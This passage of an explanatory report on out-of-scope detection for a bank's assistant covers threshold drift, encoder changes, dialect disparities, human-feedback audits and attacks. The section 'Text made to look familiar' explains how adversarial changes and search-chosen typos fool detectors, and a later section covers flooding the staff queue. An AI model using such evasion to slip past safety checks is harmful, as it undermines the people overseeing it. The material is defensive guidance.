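| In-scope queries flagged | 475 of 9,500 (5%) | 665 of 9,500 (7%) |
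| Out-of-scope queries flagged | 400 of 500 (80%) | 210 of 500 (42%) |
| Total flagged | 875 | 875 |
| Out-of-scope queries accepted | 100 | 290 |

Staff receive exactly as many queries as before, but the assistant now mishandles almost three times as many unsupported requests.

In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) tested hate-speech moderation on English posts and on the same posts rewritten in a mixture of Tamil and English. One classifier sent about the same share of each to human review (46.3% of the English posts and 44.3% of the rewritten ones), but the share of harmless posts that it automatically labelled hateful rose from 2.9% to 43.6%.

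Score quantiles give an earlier warning. The bank can save the scores from a reference month and note the values that 50%, 25%, 5% and 1% of queries exceeded. Each day, it can then calculate the share of new queries above each value. With 10,000 independent queries, chance would move the share above the old median by about 1 point either way, so 53% would suggest a real change. In the table's example, the scores of in-scope queries have risen, and since these make up 95% of traffic, the median would probably rise too. Weekends differ from weekdays and one customer may send several similar messages, so the bank should compare similar days and allow a wider margin.

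Tracking quantiles can detect a change, but labels are needed to judge whether it matters. In the example, the labels that staff record after each handover would show out-of-scope precision falling from 46% to 24%, a drop that would be hard to miss.

A bank that escalates a fixed quota of queries will see a steady escalation rate even if the queries change, so it should track the threshold. If the threshold rises week after week, the least familiar queries are becoming less familiar.

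If the cause is new wording for supported requests, the bank can add examples to the training data and reset the threshold on recent in-scope queries. A new threshold doesn't help if the score no longer ranks queries correctly. Wisell and Sekeh, who found that some scores rank tissue images the wrong way round, tested a remedy that needs a small labelled sample from the new domain. They give each score the weight

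max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

so a score that does no better than guessing on the sample has no influence. On one set of tissue images, this raised the AUROC of nine combined scores from 68.6% to 78.7%. A sample of 50 images was enough to exclude four scores. The best single score did slightly better than the combination, at 79.9%, so an operator with labelled data could also simply switch to the score that works.

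### Updated and compressed encoders

Retraining or replacing the encoder changes the representation of every query. Suppose the old encoder placed balance requests near (1, 0) and the new one places them near (0, 1). The classifier may be as accurate as before, because its final layer has learned the new positions. But if the bank keeps the old label averages, the distance from a typical balance request to its average goes from about 0 to about 1.41, and the old threshold may flag nearly every query as out of scope.

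That failure is easy to notice. If the bank recomputes the averages but keeps the old threshold, the detector can instead flag too few queries. For example, an encoder that places all queries half as far apart halves every Euclidean distance, so the detector flags almost nothing. Staff are unlikely to report this failure because it reduces their work.

Compression, which typically stores a model's weights with fewer digits, adds small errors to each representation. These errors may rarely change the predicted label but still make a Mahalanobis score unreliable, because the score magnifies deviations in directions where in-scope queries hardly vary. Suppose in-scope representations follow a normal distribution in 768 dimensions. Their squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean averages 768, and a threshold of 834 flags 5% of in-scope queries. If compression adds random errors with half the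 usual standard deviation in 600 of those directions, the average squared distance rises to 918 and the same threshold flags about 96% of in-scope queries.

Xu and colleagues place a gate in front of their classifier. Replacing the gate's MiniLM encoder invalidates the stored centres, variances and radii, which all come from one version of that encoder, even though the threshold is always 1. Because the gate has its own encoder, the bank could retrain the intent classifier without changing the gate, as long as the intents stayed the same.

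Voice assistants have more parts that can change. *Design Considerations For Hypothesis Rejection Modules In Spoken Language Understanding Systems* (2022) describes a module that decides whether to reject an interpretation, using information from both the speech recogniser and the language-understanding model. Operators have to retrain the module after updating either one, though this takes fewer resources than training those two together.

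Before releasing a new encoder, the bank can score the same 1,000 labelled queries with the old and new versions, so that any difference comes from the software. The bank should compare individual decisions as well as totals, because two versions could each flag 50 in-scope queries with only ten in common. The safest practice is to release the encoder, the score's statistics and the threshold together, under one version number.

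### Customers whose wording looks unfamiliar

An overall false-flag rate of 5% can hide large differences between customers. If a tenth of customers write in a second language, and the threshold flags 14% of their in-scope queries but 4% of everyone else's, the average is still 5%. *FairOD* (2020) warned that outlier detectors can flag people merely because they belong to a statistical minority.

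No study of out-of-scope detectors appears to report false-flag rates by dialect or first language. The nearest measurement comes from the moderation study, in which Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues trained a multilingual BERT classifier on English posts and sent every post with a top probability below 96.5% to human review. They then tested it on 3,017 posts, each in three versions.

| | English | Tamil–English mixture | Tamil |
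|---|---|---|---|
| Posts sent to review | 19.7% | 41.7% | 78.6% |
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.1% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Harmless posts automatically labelled hateful | 3.1% | 3.2% | 0.7% |

The content was the same in each column, but the mixed version went to review twice as often as the English one, and the Tamil version four times as often. The system left most of the work in Tamil to human reviewers, so an operator who looked only at automatic errors would wrongly conclude that it worked best in that language. Some of the extra reviews were presumably justified, since the classifier might have mislabelled those posts. The researchers generated the mixed posts by machine and removed about a quarter as unsuitable, so real mixed-language writing could give different results.

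The available evidence on intent classification concerns accuracy. In *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech*, Blaschke, Winkler and Plank (2025) trained four text models on requests in standard German. On average, the models chose the correct intent out of ten for 93.1% of standard German requests and 59.7% of Bavarian ones. Flagging more Bavarian queries would therefore prevent more errors, but Bavarian speakers would still get slower service. When the bank compares groups, it should separate flagged queries that the classifier would have labelled correctly from those it would have labelled incorrectly.

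Speech recognition can widen or narrow the gap. On a second set of requests, the text models averaged 58.8% on written Bavarian. On recordings of the same requests, they scored 41.9% using transcripts from the smallest version of the Whisper speech recogniser and 61.4% using transcripts from a large version. The better recognisers tended to turn Bavarian into something close to standard German, which the text models could handle. A speech model that classified the recordings directly, without transcripts, scored 72.5%.

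Detectors don't always flag misspelled text. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) added typos, swapped neighbouring words and removed accents and punctuation. Thresholds chosen on clean text met a 95% target on other clean text but missed it on noisy text. Customers who make typos may therefore get a larger number of high-confidence errors, and comparing flag rates would not reveal this.

The disadvantage doesn't always fall on speakers of non-standard English either. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), Jev, the commercial decision model that Rafe and Das also tested, was expected to be poorly calibrated on Indian English, but its calibration error there was 0.063, compared with a median of 0.157 on seven other tasks. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text on human writing in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi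 and English. The false-flag rate was 46.5% at the default threshold and zero at a threshold set to catch 90% of AI-written text. Changing the threshold may remove most of a gap that depends on it this much.

The bank can test for uneven treatment without asking customers about their background. It can pay speakers of different dialects and people writing in a second language to rewrite the same 200 in-scope queries in their own words, and then compare flag rates between the groups. With 200 queries per group, rates of 4% and 14% would have 95% intervals of roughly 2% to 8% and 10% to 20%, so a gap of that size would be clear.

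If there is a gap, the most direct remedy is to add such queries to both the training and the held-out data. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also tried classifying two versions of each post and sending the post to review when the resulting actions differed. This sent 35.5% of mixed-language posts to review, fewer than the confidence threshold did, and also let fewer hateful posts through. In use, however, a translation system would have to produce the second version, and they did not test this.

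*Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) discusses another option, setting a separate threshold for each group. This requires knowing a customer's group when the query arrives, and it doesn't help people who are treated unfairly within a group. A bank could more easily justify separate thresholds for typed and spoken queries than thresholds based on personal characteristics.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that withholding uncertain predictions can widen accuracy gaps between groups even as average accuracy improves. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) caps the error rate for every group, but groups on which the model errs more often then get fewer automatic answers. A bank therefore needs to track both error rates and acceptance rates for each group. The fallback matters too,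 because asking a Bavarian speaker to rephrase is much worse service than passing the query to a larger model that understands Bavarian.

### Text made to look familiar

Some people may word an unsupported or fraudulent request so that it resembles a supported one. Detectors are vulnerable to this because they measure resemblance to the training data, not the sender's purpose. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) showed that small changes to images can make a detector score familiar ones as unfamiliar and unfamiliar ones as familiar, without changing their content.

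*TriScore* tested whether any single score remains reliable under such changes. Ten kinds of attack altered familiar images slightly so that a classifier would mislabel them, and each detector then had to tell the altered images from unaltered ones. The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, for four image classifiers.

| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 59.6 | 61.4 | 58.4 | 60.0 |
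| Energy | 54.6 | 70.3 | 59.6 | 59.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.0 | 58.9 | 55.0 | 59.2 |
| Virtual-logit matching | 56.6 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 63.5 |
| TriScore | 62.1 | 72.0 | 63.1 | 65.9 |

Energy was the best of the four single scores on RegNet and the worst on ResNet-50. TriScore combines energy with two other signals: how little the representation would have to change for other labels to score as high as the top one, and whether the prediction stays the same when the image is flipped or cropped. It gives more weight to whichever signal is most unusual for that image.

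The combination was more robust, but still not reliable. At thresholds that caught 95% of the altered images, it also flagged 71% to 89% of the unaltered ones. The attacks did not target the detector, and TriScore does not withstand an attacker who knows how it works. On ordinary unfamiliar images, seven of the 15 competing scores had a higher average AUROC.

There is less evidence on text. Arora, Huang and He found that repeated phrases can fool perplexity scores. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* reports that one or two typos, found by search, were sometimes enough to change a classifier's decision. The original confidence did not predict this fragility, as decisions made with 99.99% confidence could be as fragile as others. The typos were chosen to change the label, not to fool an out-of-scope detector, but a query that gets a confident wrong label would also pass a detector that relies on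 a confidence threshold.

A text version of TriScore's consistency check might compare a query's label with the label of its spell-corrected version. This would catch some manipulated queries, but it would also flag more queries from customers who spell badly.

The bank should therefore not rely on the detector for security. A transfer needs its own identity check, spending limit and confirmation step, however familiar the request looks. Keeping scores and thresholds out of replies to customers also helps, as does investigating accounts that send many slight variations of one request.

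### Floods of odd queries

Someone can also harm the service by deliberately sending queries that get flagged. In the earlier staffing example, the bank's 875 daily handovers arrive over ten hours, or 87.5 an hour, and take six minutes each, so ten people can handle 100 an hour. Suppose an attacker adds 25 odd queries an hour, which increases the assistant's traffic by only 2.5%. If each takes as long as a real one, the queue grows by 12.5 an hour. After four hours, about 50 people are waiting and a new customer waits half an hour.

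A flood of flagged queries shows up as a jump in the escalation rate, here from 8.75% to about 11%, with many of the queries coming from a few accounts or having nearly the same text. A fixed quota would limit the staff's workload, but the flood would crowd out other customers' queries. If the bank escalates only the 875 queries with the highest scores and 250 of them come from the flood, 625 places remain for everyone else, and the assistant accepts the unsupported requests that no longer fit.

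The bank can reduce the damage by limiting handovers per account and keeping a separate queue for urgent requests. Staff can deal with near-identical queries as a group, and the bank can reply automatically to very unfamiliar queries from people who have not logged in. The handover limits should be generous because the detector may flag a customer with an unusual dialect several times in one honest conversation. The bank should also exclude the flood from its retraining data and from the recent scores it uses to set its threshold.

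### Misses that nobody reviews

If staff see only flagged queries, the bank never learns about the out-of-scope queries that its assistant accepted. In the drift example, out-of-scope recall fell from 80% to 42%. Staff would have seen 210 unsupported requests a day instead of 400, and might have concluded that customers were making fewer of them. Retraining on flagged queries doesn't correct this. If the assistant classifies requests for joint accounts as transfers with high confidence, staff never see those requests and can't label them.

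The remedy is to label a random sample of accepted queries. Suppose the bank checks 500 and finds 5 that are out-of-scope. The estimated rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 2.3%. For the 9,125 queries that the assistant accepts each day, this means about 91 misses, and plausibly anything from 30 to 212. If staff find 400 out-of-scope queries among the flagged ones, estimated recall is

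400 / (400 + 91) = 81%

with a range of 65% to 93%. That is precise enough to detect a collapse in recall but not a decline of a few points. If a sample of 2,000 contained 20 misses, the range would be 74% to 88%. Finding no misses among 500 would not prove that there were none, since the true rate could still be about 0.6%, or 55 a day.

Reviewers have to be accurate because misses are rare. If they wrongly marked 1 in 100 in-scope queries as out-of-scope, the sample of 500 would contain about five false misses, as many as the real ones. A second person should check every query that the first reviewer marks as a miss.

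The bank can find more misses with the same effort by sampling more heavily near the threshold, as long as it weights the results. Suppose it checks 250 of the 1,000 accepted queries closest to the threshold and 250 of the other 8,125. Each miss in the first group stands for 4 queries and each miss in the second for 32.5. If reviewers find 15 and 1, the estimate is

15 × 4 + 1 × 32.5 = 92.5 misses

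The estimate has to include the second group because it contains the confident misses. The single miss found there accounts for a third of the total, so the estimate is still very uncertain.

### Updating the threshold from human feedback

Random audits can also feed a threshold that updates itself. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, aim to keep the miss rate, the share of out-of-scope inputs that the system accepts, below a limit such as 5%. People label every flagged input and a random share p of the accepted ones, and each miss in the sample counts as 1/p misses. If the bank used p = 20% and staff found 400 out-of-scope queries among the flagged ones and 20 in the sample, the estimated miss rate would be

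(20 / 0.2) / (400 + 20 / 0.2) = 20%

Since every labelled query has a score, the bank can make the same calculation for other thresholds. The method picks the most lenient threshold at which the estimated miss rate plus a safety margin stays within the limit. The margin shrinks as people label more out-of-scope inputs. Because the system keeps checking the miss rate and adjusting the threshold, the margin has to be wide enough to cover errors in the estimates for all thresholds and at all times at once. When Vishwakarma and colleagues left out the margin, the miss rate exceeded the limit.

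The method begins by sending every input to people. In simulations with a 5% limit, it needed about 350 out-of-scope examples before it could accept anything, which took 1,770 inputs at 20% prevalence and 7,054 at 5%. For the bank, that would mean staff reading every query for most of a day. Afterwards, labelling 20% of accepted queries would add about 1,800 queries a day to the workload, more than twice the number of handovers in the original example. A smaller sample would mean less labelling but require a wider margin.

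If only the prevalence or the in-scope queries change, the miss rate at a given threshold stays the same. If the out-of-scope queries change, old labels distort the estimated miss rate, so the method can use a window of only the most recent labels. A short window reacts faster, but it keeps the margin wide and the threshold stricter than necessary. The system flags a change when the estimated miss rate minus the margin exceeds the limit. It can then discard its old labels and start again by sending every input to people. The bank has about 500 out-of-scope queries a day, so a window of 5,000 would cover at least ten days, which is slow if bill-splitting requests start suddenly.

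*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) updates the score as well as the threshold. It trains a small network on the unchanged classifier's representations, using the out-of-distribution examples that people have found so far. With energy as the starting score and no drift, the share of familiar images accepted was eventually more than 40% higher than with threshold updates alone, while the miss rate stayed below 5%. When the unfamiliar images changed to a harder kind, the miss rate temporarily rose above the limit. The rise was larger than with a fixed score because the new score had specialised in the old kind.

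Both methods assume that human labels are correct, and their guarantees apply only while the inputs don't drift. The proof for ASAT covers a more cautious version than the one used in the experiments. All the tests used images or simulated scores. Limiting missed out-of-scope queries does not limit how many queries staff must handle. If near out-of-scope queries overlap heavily with supported ones, a threshold that catches 95% of them may send most of the bank's traffic to staff.
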